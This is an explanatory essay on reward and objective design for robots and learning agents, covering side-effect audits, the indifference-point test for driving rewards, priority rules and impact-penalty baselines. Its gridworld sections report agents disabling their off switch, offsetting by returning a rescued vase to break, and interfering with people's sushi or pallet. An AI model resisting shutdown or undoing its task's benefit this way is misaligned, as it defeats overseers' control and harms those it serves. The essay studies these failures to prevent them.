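The first list is of stakeholders, and it should include people who never give the robot instructions. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues trained agents in a simulated kitchen that one cook uses after another. An agent rewarded only for its own meal left the fridge open and ruined the next cook's ingredients. An agent that also considered meals it might later cook itself learned to close the fridge. But it cleaned the kitchen without disinfecting it, which made cooking impossible for someone with allergies. It was also tall, and put the salt on a shelf where a shorter cook needed an extra step to get it. The agent that considered the next cook's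 own needs and abilities avoided all three problems by taking one or two extra steps each time. The researchers told the agents what the next cook needed, so the experiment does not show how to find this out. It suggests that designers should ask other people what they need, because imagining what they would need themselves may not be enough. *Be Considerate* extends the list to passive processes such as the climate and waterways, for which somebody else would have to answer.

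The designer's second list is of attributes, which are the things the system could move, use up or leave behind that matter to each stakeholder, along with how bad each effect could get. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar note that side effects are easier to identify when they stop the system from finishing its task than when the task succeeds. Their example is a self-driving car that obeys the traffic rules and yields to pedestrians, but drives through puddles without slowing down and soaks the people on the pavement. It therefore helps to ask what could annoy or harm someone during a trip that the objective scores as a complete success.

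The designer then builds a pair of outcomes for each attribute, identical except for that attribute, and scores both. A tie means that the objective ignores the difference, at least in that setting. For "1 if delivered, minus 0.01 per second", the results might look like this:

| What differs within the pair | Same score? | Who would object to the worse outcome? | Could allowing it save the robot time? |
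|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact or broken | yes | the owners | yes, ten seconds |
| Front door shut or left open | yes | the owners and their neighbours | yes |
| Carpet clean or muddy | yes | whoever cleans it | yes, by not wiping the wheels |
| Parcel on the left or right of the doormat | yes | nobody | no |
| Delivery in 50 or 60 seconds | no | – | – |

The designer takes each tie to the stakeholders and asks whether any would object to getting one outcome instead of the other. If nobody objects, the designer should record this so that later readers know the indifference is deliberate. If somebody does, the attribute needs a term in the objective, a separate constraint or a physical limit on what the robot can do. The most urgent cases are those where the worse outcome would save time and so raise the robot's score, because the robot will choose it whenever it can. The last row of the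 table is not a tie, but that shows only that time has some weight. The designer still needs to check whether the weight is right.

Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 possible outcomes, but varying one attribute at a time requires only ten pairs. This can miss attributes that matter only in combination. An open window, for example, may bother people only when it rains. Varying two attributes at a time would catch this case, and it is often practical because ten attributes make only 45 such combinations.

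The more serious limit is that the audit covers only attributes somebody thinks of. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia. A design team whose members all sleep in raised beds could list every object in a house without thinking of hair on the floor. The audit gives no estimate of how many such attributes it has missed, so finding no objectionable ties is weak evidence that the objective is complete.

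Involving people with different habits helps, as do reports from users. Saisubramanian and colleagues have set up a public collection of side effects that researchers can add to, and designers could take attributes from it. Klassen and colleagues suggest monitoring plans as they run for side effects as well as progress towards the goal. But Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback is expensive to collect and can be biased or delayed. Feedback also comes after the damage, such as a broken vase, so it makes sense to limit the robot's speed, spending and access even where the audit has found nothing wrong.

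## Reading the trade-offs an objective implies

An objective that leaves nothing out can still weigh one thing badly against another. A reward function published in 2017 with CARLA, a simulator for training self-driving cars, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car in collisions. By that term alone, wrecking the car lowers the reward only as much as stopping 0.02 millimetres short of the destination.

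*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for exchange rates like this one. The test uses the total scores of whole outcomes to calculate how much risk of a bad outcome the objective permits for a chance of a good one. Reading the weights is rarely enough, because the terms have different units and some accumulate throughout a trip.

### The indifference point

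The test needs three outcomes: a default that the system can be sure of, usually by doing nothing, and the success and failure that might result from trying something riskier. Let G be the total score the objective gives an outcome. If the default scores above failure and below success, there is one probability of success, p, at which the gamble and the default score the same:

G(default) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(failure).

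Solving for p gives

p = (G(default) − G(failure)) / (G(success) − G(failure)).

The indifference point, p, is the chance of success at which taking a gamble and declining it have the same expected score. A system that maximises its expected score takes the gamble whenever its chance of success is above p, so a low p means a high tolerance for failure. The designer can compare p with the lowest chance of success that the people affected would accept. Changing the score's zero point or unit does not change p.

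In an example from Knox and colleagues, a car scores −5 for staying parked, 10 for reaching its destination and −10 for crashing. Driving and staying parked have equal expected scores when the probability of success is p = 5/20 = 0.25, so the objective favours driving as long as the car has more than one success for every three crashes. This is because a success scores 15 points more than staying parked, while a crash scores only 5 points less. The penalties alone might suggest more caution, since a crash scores twice as badly as staying parked.

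They also convert p into the distance driven per crash. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash, and they assume that a crash happens halfway along the route, which adds half a trip:

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route.

For a 1 km route, the example gives 1/3 + 1/2, or about 0.83 km per crash.

If failure scores above the default, the formula gives a negative p. The objective then favours a certain crash over staying parked.

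### Driving rewards from 2017 to 2020

Knox and colleagues applied the test to research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving published between 2017 and 2020, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose 10 arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Collisions seemed impossible in one of the 10 papers' tasks, so they could score only the other 9.

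Seven of the nine reward functions gave a car that crashed halfway a higher score than one that stayed parked. The table shows two of these seven and the two that ranked the outcomes correctly.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely | p | Km per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | negative | – |
| Planner with high-level actions (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 | negative | – |
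| Crossing blocked-view intersections (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving in crowds (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The planner's reward function gives 100 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision. It also deducts 50 for running out of time, and it heavily penalises a stationary car throughout for falling short of its target speed. The researchers had included a collision penalty, but the speed penalty outweighed it.

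All seven rewards still gave the highest score to a safe arrival, so crashing would not have raised the score of a car that could always arrive safely. The problem is that they never favour leaving the car parked, even if it drives badly.

None of the nine objective functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even under the most cautious, LeTS-Drive's, a system would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as the estimate for those drivers. Knox and colleagues print a score of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive's crash, which would make p about 0.82. Their published p of 0.9617 instead follows from the −2,342 in the table, which matches the stated collision penalty. The −515.71 looks like a slip in one line of their appendix and does not affect their conclusion.

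The comparison with human drivers is rough. It uses collisions reported to the police, and the figure for drunk teenagers multiplies the ordinary rate by an estimated 37. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, which they say should not be held to real-world safety standards. Route length also affects the result. LeTS-Drive's p corresponds to about 25 safe trips per crash, but each trip is only 40 metres. With the same p, a 1 km route would give about 26 km per crash, still far short of the roughly 2,000 km the comparison implies for drunk teenagers. The survey is strong evidence that researchers in those years set poor exchange rates, but it doesn't cover how the trained cars behaved or what objectives companies use today.

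The way researchers chose the weights probably explains much of this. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the system learned to drive satisfactorily. That process selects weights that help a particular learner improve, without requiring anyone to decide how many crashes a successful trip is worth.

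One argument for keeping crash penalties low is that a system new to driving crashes often, so under a severe penalty it may correctly learn that it should not drive yet and then never drive enough to improve. Knox and colleagues reply that training could start from a system that already drives fairly well. Alternatively, the penalty could start low and rise to its proper value as the driving improves, so that the final objective has the right risk tolerance. This is a good answer in principle, because how bad a crash is does not depend on how well the car currently drives. But they did not test it, and they list a demonstration as future work.

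### From one test to a measure of agreement

Later research has made this kind of comparison part of a more general measure. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, describe earlier work by Knox and James MacGlashan as a yes-or-no check for misalignment, and propose a score for how closely a reward function matches someone's preferences. They call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of outcomes or gambles, and the researchers then count the pairs on which the reward function agrees (P) and disagrees (Q), those that only the reward function ties (X), and those that only the person ties (Y):

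coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. A tie in the reward function lowers it less than a reversal does. If a person ranks two pairs and the reward function agrees on one, the coefficient is 0.71 when the reward function ties the other pair and 0 when it reverses that pair.

A driving example in the 2025 paper scores success at 10, staying parked at 0 and a crash at −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash averages 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would refuse that gamble disagrees with that ranking, and their own indifference point is a success probability above 0.9. Asking them about a few gambles with different probabilities would narrow down their risk tolerance without requiring them to name a number.

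In a study of 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, participants chose reward functions that trained well 41% more often when they could see the coefficient. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of adjusting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Systems trained with those weights landed on the target pad in 63% of tests if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and in 20% if not. Both studies are small, but they suggest that people set weights better when they can see which preferences those weights imply.

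Each comparison in the lunar lander study was between two recorded flights, not two gambles. These are easier for an expert to judge, but a reward function can rank every outcome correctly and still have a badly wrong indifference point.

### A route that might break the vase

Suppose the delivery robot's designer adds a penalty of 0.2 for a broken vase to the earlier objective, "1 if delivered, minus 0.01 per second". The slow delivery that leaves the vase intact (A) scores 0.4 and the fast delivery that breaks it (D) now scores 0.3, so the objective ranks these two correctly.

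Now suppose the short way through the room only might break the vase. Let F be a delivery in 50 seconds with the vase intact, which scores 0.5. With A as the default, F as success and D as failure,

p = (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.5.

The robot therefore takes the fast route whenever the chance of breaking the vase is below 50%. The owners value F at 5, A at 4 and D at −95, so their indifference point is 99/100 and they would accept at most a 1% risk. If they only need the fast route to be at least as good on average as leaving the robot parked (R), which they value at 0, they can accept a risk of up to 5%.

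The same calculation for other penalties gives the following limits. The last two columns cover a day when something blocks the slow route and the robot's only alternative is to stay parked.

| Vase penalty | Fast route beats slow route if risk is below | Owners' average value at that risk | Fast route beats staying parked if risk is below | Owners' average value at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
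| 0.05 | any risk | −95 | any risk | −95 |
| 0.2 | 50% | −45 | any risk | −95 |
| 1 | 10% | −5 | 50% | −45 |
| 2 | 5% | 0 | 25% | −20 |
| 10 | 1% | 4 | 5% | 0 |

A penalty of 1 was enough to satisfy the acceptability requirement when the robot could predict exactly what each route would do. It also ranks F, A, R, D and B in the same order as the owners do, so the coefficient for those five outcomes would be 1. Yet the robot would risk the vase at odds ten times worse than the owners allow, whether its alternative is the slow route or staying parked.

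With a penalty of 2, the robot's limit is acceptable while the slow route is open but far too lenient once that route is blocked. The indifference point depends on what the robot would otherwise do, so a designer has to test every fallback it might have, including the reference state. Only the penalty of 10 gives the right limit in both columns, because it makes every term in the objective one tenth of its value to the owners.

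### What a weighted sum lets one good pay for

Even with the right penalty, the objective is still a weighted sum, so enough of one good can make up for any amount of harm. This is called compensation. Suppose the robot can carry several parcels, each worth 10 to the owners. A 50-second trip that delivers eleven parcels and breaks the vase is then worth 110 − 5 − 100 = 5, which is more than the value of A. If the owners would accept that exchange, the robot should make it. But an owner might not give up the vase for any number of parcels, and some of the parcels might be for the neighbours.

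Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding arbitrary weights by expressing everything in money. Some of the conversion rates already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life in 2020 to value small reductions in the risk of death. Using money as the common unit makes the exchange rates explicit and open to criticism, which is an improvement on trial and error.

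Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, objects that a common currency does not show that the exchange is acceptable. If a project gives one party a €1 million benefit and imposes a €1 million cost on another, the sum is zero whether or not the second party agreed. The total can therefore hide an outcome that someone would reject.

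Replacing money with points does not help, and can make the exchange rate harder to see. Wolfert observes that the rate depends on both the weights and how the designer constructs the scores. Suppose a designer scores time and the vase from 0 to 100 and gives them equal weight. If 60 seconds scores 0 and 50 seconds scores 100, ten seconds are worth one vase, and A and D tie. If 100 seconds scores 0 and an instant delivery scores 100, ten seconds are worth a tenth of a vase, even though the weights are still equal.

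Adding up terms can also make the objective indifferent between things that people value very differently. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. If the reward is proportional to progress along the route, both services score the same on average. The researchers would much prefer the second, because half a trip is usually worth less than half as much as a full one.

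### Floors for each person and each concern

One way to stop compensation is to set limits that no gain elsewhere can offset. Wolfert requires every design to satisfy

Pₖ,ᵢ(x) ≥ the minimum that person k accepts on criterion i,

for every person and every criterion, where Pₖ,ᵢ(x) is how highly person k rates design x on criterion i. A large gain on one criterion, or for one person, then cannot make up for an unacceptable result elsewhere.

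*Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* (Wolfert, 2026) builds a design method around such floors. Physics, regulations and other outside constraints determine which designs are feasible. Each participant then chooses the range of performance they will consider, rates performance within that range from 0 to 100, and may set a minimum rating above 0. The method discards every design that fails any of these limits and picks the remaining design with the highest weighted total. For the robot, the owners could require that the vase survive, and the person expecting the parcel could require delivery within 90 seconds. Outcome A satisfies both. If no route did, someone would have to relax a limit.

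These floors are stricter than the acceptability requirement v(x) ≥ v(r), which depends only on total value. The trip with eleven parcels meets that requirement, since 5 is more than 0, but violates any floor that protects the vase.

Wolfert claims that the method guarantees feasible and acceptable outcomes, and illustrates the method with a marine installation and the allocation of vessels to jobs. The guarantee depends on the quality of the limits people supply. Because the last step is a weighted sum, one person's gain can still offset another's loss as long as nobody falls below their minimum acceptable level.

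### Constraints, strict priority and slack

A floor is a kind of constraint, which is a condition that an option must meet before the objective compares it with others. Designers can also avoid compensation by ranking their goals. Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, a lower goal matters only when options tie on every goal above it. Priority with slack relaxes this by keeping every option within a set margin of the best on the first goal, then choosing among them by the second.

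Suppose the robot can take one of three routes, or stay parked at no risk to the vase:

- the slow route, which takes 60 seconds and carries no risk to the vase
- the middle route, which takes 50 seconds and carries a 0.8% risk
- the fast route, which takes 40 seconds and carries a 1.6% risk.

The owners' valuation, a weighted sum, gives these average values of 4, 4.2 and 4.4, so it selects the fast route. Capping the risk at 1% selects the middle route. Strict priority for the vase selects the slow route, which ties with staying parked on risk but also delivers the parcel. Allowing one percentage point of slack in that priority selects the middle route.

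*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) ranks safety strictly above progress, and progress above comfort, in a driving reward. Once an unsafe situation occurs, no reward should increase. The paper uses a model checker, a program that searches a model of a system for violations of a stated property, to verify that other rewards cannot compensate for a loss of safety. The check takes place before training, but it covers only the model.

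Strict priority works badly when options rarely tie. If the slow route carries a risk of one in a million, staying parked is the only option with no risk, so the robot never delivers the parcel. The owners lose a delivery worth about 4 to avoid an average loss of 0.0001. If delivery comes first, the robot will break the vase for the smallest increase in the chance of delivering. In practice, risk estimates will contain errors, and an error in the sixth decimal place could determine the choice before the robot considers any lower goal. The same difficulty affects proposals that give strict priority to letting people shut a system down.

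The indifference-point test cannot assign a number to a strict priority. If keeping the vase intact comes strictly first, any gamble that might break it ranks below the safe default, however small the risk. The gamble becomes better only when the risk is zero, so there is no probability at which the two are equal. This violates continuity, the axiom of utility theory that a rational agent has an indifference point for any three outcomes ranked from worst to best. Therefore, no objective that averages a single number over outcomes can reproduce strict priority among gambles.

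Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have studied logical specifications and objectives with several separate rewards because the usual single-number reward function cannot express certain tasks. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert recommend exploring objectives with several rewards for AI safety because human values themselves have many objectives. Keeping the rewards separate often only postpones the choice of exchange rates between them. Knox and colleagues point out that somebody must often still combine the objectives before the system can act, and that their tests also apply to how they are combined.

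Slack prevents a one-in-a-million risk from keeping the robot parked, but it also makes the robot ignore differences in risk within the margin. With one percentage point of slack, the robot would accept a 0.9% risk to save a tenth of a second, even though the owners value the time saved at 0.01 and the expected loss is 0.9. A fixed 1% constraint has the same fault, but the two rules differ when no option is safe. If the vase is so near the edge of a shelf that it has at least a 3% chance of falling whatever the robot does, a 1% constraint rules out every option, while the slack rule allows risks of up to 4%.

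The robot's choice also depends on how the designer applies the slack. If the robot compares routes two at a time, the middle route beats the slow one because it is faster and their risks are within one point of each other. The fast route beats the middle one for the same reason. But the slow route beats the fast one because their risks differ by 1.6 points, which exceeds the slack, so the robot's preferences form a cycle. Measuring every risk from the safest available option avoids the cycle, but the choice then depends on which options are available. If the slow route is open or the robot can stay parked, it takes the middle route. If the middle and fast routes are the only options, the limit rises to 1.8% and the robot takes the fast one.

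## Choosing the reference state

The acceptability requirement, v(x) ≥ v(r), depends on the reference state r, just as the slack rule depends on which available option is safest. If nothing else in the room changes, the choice of r hardly matters, because a parked robot leaves the vase as it was.

Suppose instead that someone has left a window open, and a gust will knock the vase over unless somebody shuts the window. The owners still assign 10 to a delivery, −0.1 to each second of the trip (whoever makes it), and −100 to a broken vase. The robot could ignore the window and deliver in 60 seconds, for a total value of −96, or shut it on the way and deliver in 90 seconds, for a total of 1.

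| Reference state | Owners' value | Is ignoring the window acceptable? | Is shutting it and delivering in 90 s acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state: vase intact, no parcel yet | 0 | no | yes |
| The robot does nothing from the start | −100 | yes | yes |
| The robot does nothing from this step on | −100 until it shuts the window, then 0 | yes | yes |
| Nobody switched the robot on, so an owner shuts the window and fetches the parcel in 80 s | 2 | no | no |
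| A competent person shuts the window and delivers in 70 s | 3 | no | no |

Anyone can therefore pick a reference state that makes a delivery ending with a broken vase acceptable. Researchers who study side effects call the reference state a baseline and have compared several of these candidates in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares.

### The starting state

A designer can record the starting state before the robot moves. This works well in a room where nothing else moves, because the robot must have broken any vase that has broken since.

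The starting state works badly as a baseline when other people are around because, as Amodei and colleagues warned, the agent resists their changes too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But with this baseline, under two of the three penalties they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt because eaten sushi cannot be restored. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, similarly found that their agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person.

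### Doing nothing from the start

The obvious correction is to compare the world with how it would look if the agent had done nothing throughout. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for leaving the dish alone. According to Turner and colleagues, the starting-state baseline rests on the assumption that people have already arranged the world as they want it, while this one rests on the assumption that the processes already under way will do so.

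That assumption fails when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a vase travels along the belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under most of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. Saving the vase moved the world away from the baseline, so the agent was penalized at every step until it put the vase back. The researchers call this offsetting.

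### Doing nothing from this step on

Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

Comparing each state with the one that would have resulted had the agent done nothing on the last step misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing on that step. Researchers therefore simulate what follows from the agent's action and what follows from doing nothing, with the agent idle afterwards in both cases. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

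*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that the simulation does not fix. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. The paper recommends instead using the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start, which reverses the advice that largely the same team gave in 2018.

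Their recommendation allows offsetting again, and closing the door is a welcome example of it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest telling good cases from bad by whether the effect being undone is part of the task. If the agent earns a point for every step on which the vase is intact, rather than a single reward for lifting it off the belt, it loses more reward by putting the vase back than it avoids in penalties. Using the task reward to make this distinction is sensible, because designers can usually say what a task is for more easily than they can list everything the agent should leave alone.

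A worse problem arises when doing nothing is dangerous. For a car on a winding road, the default outcome at every moment is a crash. The 2018 paper points out that such a car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee over its seats, because the crash would have spilled it too. The driving test used a parked car as the safe default, but that default doesn't work for a car that is already moving.

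### Never switching the system on

An idle robot is different from one that nobody switched on, because owners who expect the robot to fetch the parcel will wait, whereas owners without a working robot will get the parcel themselves.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses the world without the system as its baseline. In its example, the signal to switch on an AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then estimate what the world would be like if the signal had not arrived. This baseline suits a decision about whether to deploy a system at all, since the comparison includes everything people do differently because they have one. One difficulty, mentioned in a footnote, is that people whose AI failed to start would probably try again, so the baseline would soon include an AI as well.

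If the reference state is the world without the AI, it can be a disaster. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. An AI that must keep the world close to that reference state will not help aim the laser.

Armstrong and Levinstein get around this with two AIs. Each computes one coordinate and judges its impact as if the other AI were switched off. Under that assumption, the laser would miss without the other coordinate, so supplying a correct number changes little. Both AIs supply their coordinates, so the laser hits. The arrangement depends on neither AI finding out about the other. If they were robots that could see each other, each would have to explain away what it saw, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour would become undefined.

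### What a competent person would have done

For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest that following the road is a better baseline than doing nothing, but add that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. More generally, a designer could ask what a competent person would have done in the system's place. On the windy day, that person would shut the window, so a robot that drives past it or stays parked falls short of that standard.

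A reference state based on competent performance can set the standard too high. A competent courier would carry a parcel upstairs, but a robot on wheels cannot climb stairs. If the reference is a parcel delivered upstairs, nothing the robot can do is acceptable, including staying parked. People may also disagree about what competence requires.

The other four candidates avoid that disagreement partly because they serve a different purpose. Krakovna and colleagues state that their baseline represents what happens by default "rather than a safe course of action". It is meant to separate what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway. When the wind breaks the vase by the window, using this baseline correctly doesn't count the breakage as a side effect of the robot's actions. The owners may still reject a robot that could have prevented it. A designer may need one reference for working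 out what the robot caused and another for deciding whether the result is good enough.

### Measuring distance from a baseline

The methods built on these baselines add a penalty to the task's reward. In their simplest form,

total = task reward − β · d(s, b),

where s is the current state, b is the baseline, d measures how far apart they are and β is a weight. The methods differ mainly in how they define d.

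Low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein write the objective as U = u − μ · impact, where u is the task's utility and μ is the weight. The first of several definitions describes each possible world w by a list V_w of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If X means that the AI is on,

impact = the largest value, over all w, of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|.

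If the only fact on the list is whether the vase breaks, and switching the robot on raises the chance of that from 10% to 30%, the impact is 0.2. Another definition measures how much knowing X changes the expected value of many different utility functions. A third is based on how much of the evidence left in the world a very capable reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on, at odds of ten to one. As printed, that formula grows as the AI gets harder to detect, so it would have to be inverted to work as a penalty. The paper contains no experiments. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) still called a formal definition "elusive".

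Relative reachability. An older idea was to penalise an agent for being unable to get back to the baseline. Any irreversible action then costs the maximum, so an agent that has to break one egg for an omelette loses nothing more by setting fire to the kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent can no longer reach. Let reach(x, z) be the highest expected value of γⁿ that the agent can achieve, where n is the number of steps it takes to get from x to z and γ is a discount of at most 1. Then

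d(s, b) = the average over all states z of max(reach(b, z) − reach(s, z), 0).

A room with ten vases, each intact or broken, has 1,024 possible states. With γ set to 1, breaking one vase puts half of those states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives a penalty of 0.75, and breaking all ten gives 0.999. The penalty grows with the damage, but it is only about twice as large for ten vases as for one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help.

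Attainable utility preservation. Turner and colleagues replaced states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could still earn of auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent's reward is then

r(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The reasoning is that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written that goal down.

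Future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues derive a similar quantity from the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place later. The agent earns a bonus for how quickly it could complete a randomly chosen next task:

bonus = β · D · Σ F(i) · E[γ^max(nᵢ(s), nᵢ(b))].

Here F(i) is the probability of task i, nᵢ(s) and nᵢ(b) are the steps needed to complete it from the current state and from the baseline, and D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. With γ = 0.99, a task that takes 10 steps from the baseline but 20 from the current state contributes 0.82 rather than 0.90. A task that is impossible from the baseline contributes nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent is indifferent, by design, to tasks that need the sushi after the customer has eaten it. When nothing happens by chance, this bonus creates the same incentives as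 relative reachability, and the researchers prove that doing nothing maximises it, so it gives the agent no reason to interfere.

Chance complicates this. If a visitor knocks over the vase on 10% of visits, the agent should leave the visitor alone on those visits and protect the vase on the rest. To do that, the agent must know whether the current visit is one of the 10%, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to achieve this outside a simulation.

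### The gridworld and SafeLife tests

Turner and colleagues tested variants of their method on five kinds of unwanted behaviour. Relative reachability penalised only losses, measured against a baseline in which the agent had done nothing from the start.

| Agent | Pushes a crate into a corner | Bumps into a person | Disables its off switch | Puts the rescued vase back | Stops the pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
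| No penalty | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Attainable utility, nothing from this step on | no | no | no | no | no |
| The same, but penalising only losses | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Attainable utility, starting state | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, nothing from the start | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Relative reachability | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The choice of baseline accounts for the last two columns. The off-switch result depends partly on whether the penalty covers gains as well as losses. Avoiding shutdown lets an agent do more than it otherwise could, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it. The evidence on the starting-state baseline is mixed, since Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off switch alone with that baseline.

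The future-task method did well in equally small worlds. With a baseline and exact calculation, the 2020 agents never touched the sushi and caused no side effects in the three other gridworlds where the calculation was feasible. Without the baseline, they took the sushi every time. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes, where a neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 without the bonus.

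*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test. It is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so small disturbances can spread. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents to create or remove certain cells and measured how much they disturbed green patterns that earned no reward. Even with a single automatically generated auxiliary reward, attainable utility preservation reduced side effects to 28%, 39% and 63% of the unpenalised agent's level on three tasks, and to about three-quarters on a fourth. On the task with the 39% figure, the only one where new cells kept appearing at random, the penalised agent also earned 11% more reward.

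A simple penalty for any difference from the starting state caused even fewer side effects on two of the other tasks, though the agent earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, the agent with that penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. The results are encouraging for 2020, but the researchers tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. They also scored side effects by their distance from what would have happened naturally, so an agent that improved a green pattern would have scored as badly as one that damaged it.

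### Why distance is not acceptability

None of the four formulas contains v, the stakeholders' own valuation. The low-impact penalty is 0.2 whether switching the robot on lowers the vase's chance of breaking from 30% to 10% or raises it from 10% to 30%. Attainable utility preservation also penalises both gains and losses. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising both can hinder desirable changes, but penalising only losses let agents disable their off switches.

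Relative reachability penalizes only losses of reachability, but not every loss is bad. A robot that safely destroys expired medicine would be penalized for making every state that contains the medicine unreachable. The measure also considers only what the robot itself can reach. The future-task bonus, as *Be Considerate* describes it, likewise depends on the agent's own ability to complete later tasks. The tall kitchen agent that put the salt on a high shelf could still reach it easily, so such a bonus would hardly have discouraged it from inconveniencing the shorter cook.

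A distance also needs a weight, and there may not be a good one. For example, the objective could be "1 if delivered, minus 0.01 per second", with β subtracted for each thing in the building that the robot changes. In the quiet room, the slow delivery A changes only the parcel's position and scores 0.4 − β. The fast delivery D also breaks the vase and scores 0.5 − 2β. The robot chooses D if β is below 0.1, chooses A if β is between 0.1 and 0.4, and stays parked if β is higher.

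Now suppose that every delivery also requires unlatching a gate, opening a door, calling the lift and shifting the doormat. A then scores 0.4 − 5β and D scores 0.5 − 6β. The robot breaks the vase if β is below about 0.083 and stays parked if it is above. No value of β makes it choose A, because any β large enough for A to outscore D also makes staying parked score higher than both.

Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer who starts with a huge weight and lowers it until the AI does something useful could miss the safe range, if there is one. The AI might do nothing through a million reductions, and the next could skip the safe range entirely. Experiments have also shown that too high a weight keeps agents from acting usefully. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 − λ, so agents with λ above 1 never finished. In SafeLife, agents with a high enough weight stopped moving.

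Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight for each gridworld by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences. That is fair for comparing methods, but a designer who had such a score would not need the penalty. In 2020 they instead used the largest weight that still let the agent do its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation so that the weight rises after an observed loss and falls after a safe action. This keeps the long-run rate of losses near a chosen target, though someone still has to decide what counts as a loss.

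### A target or a minimum

A distance penalty makes the reference state the best one, task reward aside, while the acceptability requirement makes it the worst one still allowed. *Rule-Induced Behavior of Fuzzy Scalar Objective Functions for Reliable Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Frommann, 2026) shows how much this matters in a setting simple enough to check exhaustively.

Each design in the study has two costs, and fuzzy rules classify it by degrees as desirable, tolerable or undesirable. If d, t and u are the total strengths of the rules for each class, the objective to minimise is

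(½t + u) / (d + t + u).

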